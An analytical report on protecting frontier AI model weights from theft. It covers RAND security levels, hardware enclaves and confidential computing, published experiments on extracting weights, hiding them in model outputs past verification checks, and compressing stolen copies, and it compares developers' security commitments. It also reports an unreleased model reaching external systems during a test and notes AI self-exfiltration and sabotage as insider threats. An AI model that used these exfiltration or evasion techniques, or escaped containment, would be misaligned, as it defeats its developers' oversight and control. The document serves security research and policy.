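SL5 offers two ways to store weights. The first is a completely isolated network, a stricter version of interface C. RAND expected companies to use it for training and at least the research that needs direct access to the weights. Data should rarely be removed, and several people must approve each removal. The storage device used must have a capacity of at most 1% of the size of the full weights, and no more than 50 GB may leave per month in any form.

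This limit is loose. For a 1 TB model, it allows 600 GB a year, which is 12 times the 5% cap at SL4 and enough to smuggle out a 4-bit copy in five months. Security therefore depends mainly on the human reviewers, who would have to notice weights hidden in a large file of experimental results.

The second option is a hardware security module, or HSM, designed for machine learning. An HSM is a tamper-resistant device that uses a secret on request but never releases it. The certificate authorities that vouch for websites keep their most important keys in HSMs. RAND's version would hold the weights and support only fine-tuning and inference. The hardware would restrict the loss function and other settings so that nobody could extract the weights within the number of requests expected over the device's lifetime. RAND expected companies to use these devices for every production copy, including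 those that serve the public. It thought the approach far more robust than its other recommendations because no group of employees, however large, could access the weights except through a few fixed operations.

RAND knew of no device of this kind, and one would be much harder to build than an ordinary HSM. An encryption key might be 32 bytes long, and a 1 TB model is about 30 billion times larger. Large models also run on many chips that constantly exchange data, so the protected area has to cover all the chips and the links between them. RAND left open how far researchers could change the loss function, how to copy weights from one device to another, and how to keep weights synchronised between chips during training. It also asked for an enclosure that meets level 6 of FIPS 140-3, but that US government standard has only four levels.

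If training inside the device is not feasible, RAND would have the company train the model on the isolated network and load it into the device there. The device would then be the only thing allowed to carry the weights out of the room.

### The SL5 Task Force's design

The SL5 Task Force formed in March 2025 to make SL5 achievable, after RAND had judged it out of reach in 2024. Thiergart and Philip Reiner lead the task force, which had about 40 members in May 2025 and 100 in its technical group alone by March 2026. It wants US AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. The Institute for Security and Technology warned in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, on the default path, companies seem unlikely to reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research.

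The Task Force's draft standard of March 2026 adds to an existing US government catalogue of security controls and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Thiergart and colleagues propose an isolated company network containing even more isolated areas, called Weight Enclaves, where all work that needs direct access to the weights takes place. Each enclave occupies a single site and has no direct network connection to any other enclave.

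The enclaves combine features of all three of RAND's interfaces. Like interface A, they run only code that the company has tested, approved and signed. Like interface B, they limit output, but with hardware that would still work if every other defence failed. Like interface C, they have no connection to the internet. The draft gives no figure for the output limit, such as RAND's 5%, and leaves companies to set it according to the size of the model and the threat.

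Unlike interfaces B and C, the enclaves don't allow researchers to run whatever they like. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding there, so an interpretability researcher could not look at some weights and then decide what to examine next. She would have to write the analysis, wait for tests and a signature, run it, and start again if the result raised a new question. This is safer than RAND's isolated room, where a dishonest researcher can run anything, but it may be a serious obstacle to exploratory work. The draft allows quicker experiments outside the enclaves, in the wider isolated network, where AI models can write and run research code in confined environments. The Task Force considers it an open question whether companies can enforce rules about approved code for training, fine-tuning and interpretability.

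Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to work within the output cap. The company could remove the model's hidden reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, or send out only combined results. It could also have the most capable model write a high-level plan for an experiment and let a less capable one outside the enclave carry it out. These ideas are more practical for the proposal's main intended user, a company close to fully automating its AI research, because it would earn less of a model's value from selling answers to customers and so would need to send out less data. The plan assumes that the weights are much larger than the necessary output, and the draft says companies need other controls if they aren't.

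The cap also affects training, because anything too big for it has to travel between enclaves on encrypted physical media. This may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. One speculative option in the draft is to synchronise the sites once a day by carrying storage devices between them.

The draft's acknowledgements include Anthropic's deputy security chief and OpenAI's security chief, with a note that this doesn't imply endorsement. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, included talks on the SL5 draft and a RAND standard for SL3 in a July workshop on AI data centres.

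RAND has also become more optimistic about one part of the problem. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, describes an SL5 facility that, according to RAND, companies could build today with proven technologies. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. It also uses formal methods, mathematical proofs that a component behaves as specified. The facility only runs trained models, so the design contradicts the 2024 judgement less than it seems to. RAND recommends it for national security and emergency response, where it wouldn't have to handle the traffic of a public chat service or meet the needs of people who train or study models.

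Two proposals from outside the Task Force concern the hardware. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* called for a national effort to reach SL5. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examined ways to modify AI accelerators, from software changes to custom hardware, and concentrated on a separate processor to enforce rules on the chip and a secure enclosure around it. This design is similar in structure to RAND's HSM, but the paper is a design study, not a product.

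### Confidential computing in the chips now on sale

Confidential computing is the part of RAND's plan that chip makers have done most to build. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes how confidential computing could protect a model that is answering users. The developer encrypts the weights before sending them to the server. The server's hardware then produces a signed statement, called an attestation, of which code it has loaded. A key service checks the statement and allows decryption only if the code is the version the developer approved. Other programs on the machine, including the operating system, can't read the protected memory.

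In the stronger of the two versions for chips with built-in support, only the accelerator can decrypt the weights, and the server's main processor passes along data it can't read. In the weaker version, a protected area on the main processor decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator, so the developer has to trust two protected areas instead of one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a company with a dangerous model may want to isolate the weights from the start of training, so that even the company can't read them directly. Their design covers only inference, though, not training, fine-tuning or interpretability. They also point out that insecure backups could defeat the scheme.

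NVIDIA's H100 was the first graphics processor to support confidential computing, a feature it gained in 2023. According to elsiejang1's blog post *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the H100 controls access to its memory but does not encrypt the contents while running, and its generation does not support confidential computing for large-scale training. The next generation, Blackwell, began to address the training limitation and encrypts traffic between chips. Thiergart and colleagues still found Blackwell short of SL5, because its memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area in the main processor instead of the accelerator itself.

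NVIDIA's latest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack of 72 graphics processors and 36 main processors. It goes further by encrypting every data connection within the rack, including the links between the graphics processors, according to VentureBeat. NVIDIA now lists it as in full production. A model the size of Kimi-K2.5 fits on a single large server, so a company could keep the whole model within one encrypted rack. This solves a large part of the problem of spreading an HSM over many chips, but encrypted connections don't protect the weights if the developer signs code that can output them.

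Physical attacks remain a weak point. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a processor and its memory through a device inserted between them. NVIDIA's confidential computing relied on protected areas in Intel and AMD processors, and SecurityWeek quoted the researchers as saying that their attack also breaks the attestation of NVIDIA's graphics processors. Someone with physical access to a server could therefore make an unprotected machine appear genuine and receive weights meant for a protected one. Intel (2025) responded that physical attacks of this type remain outside the scope of its product's defenses, but RAND's first condition for SL4 is that the protected area resists physical attack. The Vera Rubin rack uses NVIDIA's own main processors, which TEE.fail did not test.

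Until chips meet that condition, a company must rely on guards and locked rooms to keep people away from the servers. It has less control over who can reach them when it rents computing from a cloud provider, and very little when it installs a model on a customer's premises.

In early 2026, elsiejang1 found that only NVIDIA's accelerators had confidential computing built into the chip. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips had other security features, such as checks on a machine's startup software, but no equivalent memory encryption. AMD's accelerators could join a protected area on the main processor, an approach that Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider a fallback. Anthropic trains and runs its models on chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon. Such a company could keep its most sensitive weights on NVIDIA hardware, but it then couldn't use its other chips for its best model.

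## Experiments on what leaks through a limited interface

RAND's three interface designs all assume that people can get useful results from a model without getting its weights. Since 2024, researchers have tested parts of this assumption in controlled experiments. In some, they acted as an ordinary user trying to work out the weights from the model's unaltered outputs. In others, they acted as an attacker who had taken over the server running the model and hid pieces of the weights in normal-looking answers.

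### The last layer of commercial models

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, were the first to extract exact weights from commercial language models through the public interface. OpenAI let them try this on five of its models: ada, babbage, babbage-002 and two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo.

A language model's last layer multiplies an internal vector of a few thousand numbers by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries. Because all the scores come from so few numbers, someone who collects enough full lists of scores can work out the length of the vector and then the matrix. OpenAI's interface showed only the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose. Each feature had ordinary uses, but a customer could combine them to work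 out every score.

For ada and babbage, Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole matrix for $4 and $12 in fees. The copy was nearly exact, apart from an unknown linear transformation that the outputs don't reveal. They also found the vector length of all five models, and OpenAI confirmed the numbers. They estimated that recovering the last layers of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models would cost $2,000 and $8,000, and chose not to do it.

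The last layer is a small part of a model. In a model with a trillion weights, vectors of 7,000 numbers and a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, it holds about 917 million weights, less than 0.1% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the extracted layer. They also saw no obvious way to extract a second one, because non-linear steps separate the earlier layers from the output.

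OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 service had the same weakness, changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding more of the output may only increase the number of queries an attacker needs. Carlini and colleagues could still recover the scores from an interface that showed no probabilities, using about 15 times as many queries. In October 2025, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta wrote in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that OpenAI's interfaces still let customers find the log-probability of any token.

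Finlayson and colleagues also recovered finer details of the last layer, including some that the 2024 attack had left ambiguous, but only from a model with a million weights and vectors of 64 numbers. The computation needed grows with the sixth power of the vector length, so a model with vectors of 7,000 numbers would need more than a trillion times as much.

### Inner layers and research interfaces

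Two studies from August 2026 reached the inner layers by assuming much more access, with an attacker who could send any vector straight into one block of the model and read the exact result. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, recovered single blocks from the open model families Qwen, Llama and Gemma. When the blocks ran in high-precision arithmetic, the copies had median errors below 1% on the outputs tested. In four tests with the lower-precision number formats that models normally use, the median errors were between 0.3% and 5%, and no copy matched every stored weight.

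In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) attacked small image-recognition models. With 8,193 queries to one block, they recovered much of the structure of its weights. They then built a substitute block, and the model with the substitute agreed with the original on more than 92% of images. Rounding the outputs or adding noise weakened the attack at first, but Hasan and Vassilev restored most of its accuracy by adapting their queries.

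Shi and Fu wrote that working out a block's results from a model's final outputs "remains unsolved", so neither attack threatens a chat service. A research gateway might be more exposed, because interpretability researchers often insert a vector into the middle of a model and record what the next part does with it. If a company certified such a function for interface A, its staff would have the access that both studies assumed.

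Even then, size would be a serious obstacle. The number of queries in Hasan and Vassilev's method grows with the square of the vector length, and their vectors had only 64 numbers. At 7,000 numbers, the method would need about 98 million queries and return about 1.4 TB of results for a single block, which is more than an entire 1 TB model. Almost any output limit would stop this extraction, but RAND set none for interface A at SL3.

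### What training interfaces add

A training interface leaks more per query because interface A's backward function returns gradients. In the simplest model, *y = w · x*, the gradient of the output with respect to the input is *w*, so one query reveals all the weights.

The weights of larger networks are harder to extract, but gradients still help an attacker copy their behaviour. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that use explanations of a model's decisions, describes an experiment by Milli and colleagues on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Training a copy to 95% accuracy took 10 queries that returned gradients, or 1,000 that returned only the predicted digit. A gradient contains a number for each of the image's 784 pixels, so ten gradients carry far more information than a thousand labels. On two larger image networks, gradients cut the number of queries roughly tenfold.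 These copies imitate the original's behaviour but don't share its weights. According to Carlini and colleagues, however, Milli and colleagues showed in 2019 that gradients are enough to make a nearly bit-for-bit copy of very simple two-layer networks.

A training interface can also reveal what the ordinary interface withholds. *Fun-tuning* (2025) found in its tests that the training loss reported by Google's fine-tuning service for Gemini rose and fell with log-probabilities that the Gemini interface did not provide. The paper is about crafting malicious prompts, not stealing weights, but a company that hides log-probabilities to protect its model's last layer also has to keep its training service from revealing them.

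Nobody appears to have published a test of how much functions like RAND's forward and backward passes reveal about a large language model's weights. This gap is important because interface A is the design meant for fine-tuning.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

An attacker who controls the server can read the weights directly and only needs a way to send them out, which a service that answers customers always provides. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, studied how much data an attacker could hide in a model's choice of words, and how much checking the answers would reduce that amount.

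The check works because a model picks each token using pseudorandom numbers that depend on a starting value, the seed. A separate, trusted server takes a random sample of answers, runs them through the same model with the same seeds, and compares the tokens. Even without tampering, the tokens don't always match, because chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run. But in the experiments, about 2% of tokens could have come out more than one way, so an attacker could hide little data without failing the check.

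Rinberg and colleagues tested this on four open models of 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. On the largest, the check cut the information that could leave unnoticed to under 0.5% of the maximum, while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of honest tokens. This makes a theft at least 200 times slower, so a 1 TB model that could leave in a day without the check would take more than 200 days. The 0.5% is an upper limit, so a real attacker would probably get less.

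The result depends on the trusted server and its logs being intact, and on the attacker being unable to predict which answers the server will check or to use other signals, such as the timing of the answers. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway that would remove signals hidden in timing and network headers, but they have not built it. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, found that the slowdown fell to between 60 and 118 times when the attacker also chose the prompts.

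Slowing a theft is most useful if someone notices it in the meantime, but a reliable alarm is harder to build. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested four models of up to 32 billion weights. They first set the 2025 check to raise an alarm as soon as it classed a token as dangerous. It raised false alarms on nearly every simulated stream of 250 harmless answers and completely missed an attacker who didn't know the seeds.

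Their own method adds up weak evidence over many answers. It caught the same attacker after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model, with no false alarms. It did worse against an attacker who knew the seeds and leaked slowly. On one 30-billion-weight model, it caught none of the slow leaks within 250 answers, including one at 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, leaking 100 GB of weights would take about 26 trillion tokens, but leaking a 32-byte encryption key would take only about 8,400. Output checks are therefore a poor defence for small secrets, such as the keys that decrypt the weights.

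### How small a stolen copy can be

All of these theft times depend on how far a thief can shrink the model first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of RAND's tenfold safety margin.

Ordinary compression has to leave a model that runs fast, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with some extra training. Brown and colleagues compressed two small open models far beyond the usual 4 bits per weight and then trained them briefly on text. They tested the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

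| Model | Bits per weight | Size compared with 16-bit original | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | Full size | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 1/8 | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 1/14 | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 1/28 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | Full size | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 1/5 | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 1/7 | 61.2% |
| | 1.52 | 1/11 | 48.5% |

The smaller model was almost as good at a fourteenth of its size, so RAND's margin of ten would have been too small for it. The larger model lost 22 points at about a tenth of its size, which suggests the margin can be enough. However, Brown and colleagues repaired the larger model with only 50 million tokens of text, compared with a billion for the smaller one, so a thief who used more text might do better. The MMLU scores also don't reflect all the damage. At 1.15 bits, the smaller model typically assigned the correct next token in ordinary web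 text about a third less probability than the original did.

A 1 TB frontier model would shrink to about 72 GB if it compressed as well as Qwen2-1.5B. Stealing the compressed weights would still take about seven years under RAND's guideline, which limits output to 1% of the model's size per year. Brown and colleagues suspect that large models compress better than small ones, and estimated that Llama-3-70B might shrink 160-fold. At that ratio, a 1 TB model would shrink to about 6 GB, which could be stolen in under eight months under the same guideline. But they based this estimate on how close the compressed weights were to the originals, and did not fully test what the compressed model could do.

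Brown and colleagues also tried three defences. The first, training a model to resist compression, made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress. The second was to keep transforming the weights so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. An attacker could easily realign and reuse a single layer, but recovering the whole model this way was much harder. The third was a watermark that records where and when a copy of the weights was in use. It took a tenth of a second to compute for one layer and survived further training. They thought the watermark was the most attractive of the three, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it, and it can only help after a theft.

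Finally, they modelled the theft of a 1.8-trillion-weight model through a text service. The attacker controls 200,000 accounts, each receiving ten pages a day, and can hide data in a tenth of the text. Extracting the full 3.6 TB would take about 16 years, and a copy compressed 32-fold would take about six months. At that level of compression, even Qwen2-1.5B would have lost some of its ability. These estimates assume that nobody checks the answers. A check that achieves the 200-fold slowdown would limit the leak to about 0.085 bits per token, and extracting the compressed copy would take around 22 years. With a 60-fold slowdown, it would take between six and seven years.

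### From small tests to a whole frontier model

Attacks through public interfaces have extracted one layer of a commercial model. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) describes complete recovery as impractical for models with billions of weights, partly because the resources needed for the known methods grow quickly with vector length.

Compression may have the opposite trend. The largest model that Brown and colleagues compressed, repaired and tested had 7 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 400 times as many. Lee and colleagues compressed Kimi-K2.5, which is closer to the right scale, but they wanted a model that runs efficiently, so they compressed it much less than a thief could.

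It is less clear how well output checks would work on a frontier model. In the tests by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, the two mixture-of-experts models had three to four times as many harmless mismatches as the other two, which made slow leaks harder to detect. Four models are too few to show that the mixture-of-experts design caused the difference, but many of the largest models use it.

No published experiment appears to have tested the main case RAND's access rules address, in which a researcher with valid credentials tries to take a large model's weights through a certified gateway. The published attacks were on public services, isolated blocks, or servers that an attacker was assumed to control already. No one seems to have publicly tested an output-limited server against hostile code, whether written by a person or an AI agent. MMLU scores also don't show whether a heavily compressed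 frontier model would keep the abilities that make its theft dangerous, such as finding software vulnerabilities.

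## What developers have promised and what rules require

Developers began promising to restrict access to model weights in 2023, before RAND had finished its study. Since then they have published policies that tie security to a model's abilities, and the European Union and California have made rules. These documents show what companies intended or were required to do, which is weaker evidence than a working control. Their wording matters because it determines who counts as an attacker, which staff a limit covers and whether anyone outside the company could tell if it broke a promise.

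### Early pledges

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, made voluntary commitments to the White House to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to people whose jobs require it, and set up a programme to detect insider threats. A company could keep the promise about access without removing anyone's access, because the hundreds of people Nevo described arguably needed it for their jobs. Narrow interfaces would change how much access a job requires, but the commitments don't mention them.

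OpenAI mentioned a narrow interface in October 2023, in a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit. It wrote that it did not distribute the weights of its most capable models outside OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, and that it gave third parties access through an API, an interface through which other software sends requests to a model. The API limited customers' access but did not restrict OpenAI's own staff.

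At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including xAI, promised to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased weights. This promise was vaguer than the White House text because it included no rule about who may have access. Their more important commitment was to publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set out the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a dangerous level of capability. These frameworks now contain most of the companies' public promises about weights.

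### Which insiders Anthropic's standard covers

Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The May 2025 version is the most explicit about who might steal the weights. It required a set of protections called the ASL-3 Security Standard for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.

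Under the standard, Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic excluded these attackers because, it said, further testing should confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous.

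Anthropic named "weight access minimization and monitoring" as one of several access controls it expected to use, along with encryption and physical security. It did not say how many people could access the weights or mention interfaces that make them hard to copy. It expected to need 5–10% of its employees in security or closely related work, and it listed RAND's report among the guidance it would follow "where appropriate".

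In a footnote, Anthropic limited its promise about employees to guarding against "basic" insiders, whom it defined as people with neither permanent nor temporary access to systems that process the weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who has permanent access or can request temporary access. The standard therefore covered a sales employee who tries to break into the research cluster, but not a researcher who already works on it.

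This is almost the reverse of RAND's approach at SL3, where RAND had in mind an insider with real access to the system. Anthropic's definition also fits badly with RAND's rule against standing access, because an engineer who can ask for access when needed is as far out of scope as one with permanent access. If a company moved 200 engineers from permanent to on-request access, theft would become harder, but the standard would still include no commitment to protect against any of them. A researcher who runs code on an output-limited server would probably be out of scope too, since that server processes the weights.

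Anthropic added this exclusion on May 14, 2025, eight days before it announced that it was applying ASL-3 protections for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The change narrowed the standard, which had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until then, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

In explaining the change, Anthropic said the weapons scenario it was worried about involves large numbers of people with an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets a model past its safeguards, than from theft. It also judged that the relatively few employees capable of stealing a model did not affect the risk much. For the automated research threshold, it was more concerned that AI systems might sabotage the company from within.

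The argument about large numbers of people holds only if a thief keeps the model private. An employee who thinks AI should be open to everyone, one of the motives Nevo said recruiters build on, might publish the weights. Then a great many people would have an unguarded model, and Anthropic couldn't patch it the way it can patch a jailbreak. The argument about the small number of capable employees is better, but it depends on the number staying small, and the policy doesn't state it. It also supports minimising access, because if the standard leaves out everyone with access, the amount of risk it leaves out depends mainly on how many people have access.

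Anthropic may still have had controls on these people, though the standard left them out. It said it was committed to improving its protections against them as it prepared for higher security levels. But a company could not claim to have met SL3 just because it had met ASL-3 in full.

### From requirements to recommendations

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. The version that took effect in July 2026 separates the company's own plans, which it intends to follow whatever its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. RAND's scale appears only in the recommendations. Anthropic thinks developers would likely need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, and for models that could automate or dramatically speed up research.

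Anthropic's own plan is more modest than the industry-wide recommendations, which it says it cannot commit to alone. For the weapons threshold, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses of the model. For automated research, it promises to complete ambitious security research projects, keep central logs of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish reports on the risks.

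In 2025, by contrast, the policy set protection against theft by state-level attackers as the minimum for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic could not meet a security standard, it was to find an equivalent stopgap, such as moving the weights to an isolated, single-purpose network. If that failed, it was to delete the weights and pause training of any model as capable until the security was in place. The 2026 policy has no such rule. Instead, Anthropic's chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the safeguards are adequate, and explain in a published Risk Report why they think the benefits justify the risks.

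Anthropic justified the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if a careful developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. How well this applies to stolen weights depends on who is ahead. If a rival has an equally capable but badly guarded model, a spy agency can steal that one, and one company's expensive defences achieve little. If Anthropic has the best model, its weights are the ones worth stealing, and their theft is no less harmful because rivals are careless. Anthropic partly allows for this by promising that, when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

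OpenAI's policy has a narrower version of the same exception. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces the change, and its safeguards stay stronger than the other developer's.

Critics thought Anthropic had given up too much. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the company promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. That is a fair description of how the decisions work, although Anthropic now publishes more information. Every three to six months it releases a Risk Report, which must describe the security measures in place and how well they work. It must also track and report noteworthy departures from that description. An outside reviewer must see the full report if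 it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a review of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether the safeguards work.

The recommendations call for stronger protection against insiders than any other company text discussed here. At the automated-research threshold, Anthropic thinks that even malicious employees with the highest level of access should gain no significant ability to cause a catastrophe. It suggests dividing up access inside the company and monitoring employees "up to and including the company's CEO". Its 2025 standard had placed these people out of scope. However, this is only a recommendation, and Anthropic has not promised to provide this protection.

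Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets out the company's more specific plans, which it calls public goals, not hard commitments. The main security goal is to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 2027, meant to make it harder for attackers to compromise the company's model weights and training. The public version omits the list, so readers can't tell whether it includes narrower interfaces or giving fewer people access. All full-time employees can read the complete version.

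A second goal, due in January 2027, is to record all critical AI development work in one place and use AI to search the records for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees and by AI systems. Unlike RAND's strategy, this one leaves people's access as it is and aims to catch misuse. It could cover AI agents, which are left out of counts of people with access, but it helps less against theft that takes minutes, unless the transfer can be stopped as soon as the system raises an alarm.

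Anthropic has wavered over isolated networks. In May 2026, it postponed a project to test them, planned for the middle of that month, until the end of September so it could concentrate on its general list of improvements. It said early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years. In October, it said it had built a prototype and planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future. That plan covers inference, but the roadmap sets no date for moving research on the weights into such an environment.

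### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), one of two OpenAI policies that deal with weights, lists security practices the company requires for models it rates as having High capability in an area such as biology or hacking. Staff get access according to their job and need to know. Access "must be strictly limited" and protected by strong multi-factor authentication, and it "may require additional approvals". Several people have to approve changes to critical infrastructure. This resembles RAND's multiparty rule, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the software that handles the weights counts as critical infrastructure.

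The list includes neither interfaces that resist copying nor limits on how much data can leave. OpenAI wrote that it protects against "external and internal adversaries" without saying how capable these might be. That sounds broader than Anthropic's promise, but outsiders can't tell whether it is, because OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, didn't say which attacks it didn't expect to stop. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch wanted OpenAI to name the attackers it planned to withstand, as Anthropic had, and to publish some results of its security tests. It also wanted a stronger principle, such as making it really hard even for staff to download the weights.

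OpenAI's higher rating, Critical, calls for safeguards while a model is still in development, which is when researchers need the most access to its weights. In April 2025, the company had no such model and left the details to an update it expected to publish before reaching that level. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, may meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On the same day, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework, so it seems to have developed the model before finishing the rules for it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was also tightening network access and permissions across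 its research systems, after an unreleased model had reached external systems during a test. These changes are meant to contain models, but the limits on outgoing connections would also hinder a person trying to send out a copy of the weights.

The second policy, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), comes closer to RAND's advice. OpenAI published it in May 2026 to explain how it complies with Californian and EU rules. It has a separate entry for hardening interface access to unreleased weights. Only authorised staff have such access, and OpenAI regularly reviews their permissions, monitors their access and limits its rate. Protection for the stored weights includes encryption, detailed logs and approval by more than one person. Models run in confined environments that restrict outgoing connections by default.

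OpenAI gives no figures for any of this, and it says only that it "may" monitor and log how it grants access. A rate limit could also mean several things. RAND's output limit caps the amount of data that leaves, but a limit on the number of requests would do little if each request can return the scores for every token in the vocabulary.

The framework's scope is also a problem. OpenAI applies its risk processes to covered models that it has released to outsiders, but only "in some cases" to models it uses internally, and a company's most valuable weights may belong to a model it hasn't released. The security entries refer to frontier models in general, so they may well cover internal models, but the document isn't clear on this.

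| | Anthropic, May 2025 (ASL-3) | Anthropic, July 2026 policy and roadmap | OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | "Weight access minimization", no number | Promises to keep ASL-3 protections; recommends dividing up access | Access "strictly limited", no number | Authorised staff only, no number |
| Interfaces that resist copying | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes, in general terms |
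| Output limits | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Rate limits, no figure |
| Isolated environments | A possible stopgap | Planned for running models | Isolated workloads and divided networks | Confined environments with restricted outgoing connections |
| Attackers excluded | Targeted state operations, a few very capable groups, insiders with access | No list | No list | No list |
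| RAND's levels | Cites the report but no level | SL4, as a recommendation for the industry | Not named | Not named |

### The other large developers

Google DeepMind has used RAND's scale more directly than the others. Its framework, as revised in September 2025, matches dangerous capabilities to recommended security levels, from SL2 for several kinds of misuse to SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. Outsiders can look up what each level involves in RAND's report, including the limits on people and interfaces that start at SL3. However, a company can align itself "generally" with a level and still skip individual measures. Most of the misuse thresholds also call only for SL2, which allows the whole development team to have access to the weights.

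Meta's framework of February 2025 ties access to risk. Meta would not release a model in its high-risk category and would limit access to a core research team. If a model reached the critical category, Meta would stop development and limit access to a small number of experts. In its framework of the same month, Microsoft promises to restrict the weights of its most capable models to core research, safety and security teams. Both companies describe who should have access, but neither describes a gateway for them. A core research team at a large company could have several hundred members, above RAND's cap of 100.

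In its framework, also from February 2025, Amazon promises security measures against unauthorised access to the weights of models that cross its thresholds. The promise does not cover how many people the company authorises. In August 2025, xAI said its security was sufficient to keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. Claiming that result is bolder than promising to use certain controls, but xAI offered little that would let an outsider check the claim. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, has since given the companies reason to revise all these texts.

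### The EU Code of Practice

The most detailed official provisions on access to weights are in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025. The Code describes one way to meet the EU AI Act's requirement that developers of the most capable models provide adequate cybersecurity. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show compliance by other means. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the "presumption of conformity" a strong incentive to sign, because regulators will assume that a company that follows the Code also complies with the Act.

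OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers model weights, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to comply with the EU AI Act.

The chapter protects "unreleased" weights, meaning weights that the public can't download, even if millions of people use the model through a chat service. Each signatory must write a Security Goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outside attackers other than states, defined in terms that closely follow RAND's description of a cybercrime syndicate. They must also include insiders and any other attackers the signatory expects, so each company decides how far it has to defend itself against states.

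The Code counts both human staff and AI models that try to copy themselves out as insiders, and one of its examples is a senior member of the research team. Anthropic's 2025 standard excluded that kind of person from the threats it covered. Anthropic signed the Code within three months of making that exclusion, so its Security Goal for the EU should cover insiders whom its own policy did not. Its submission to regulators would show how it reconciled the two, but the public sees only a summary.

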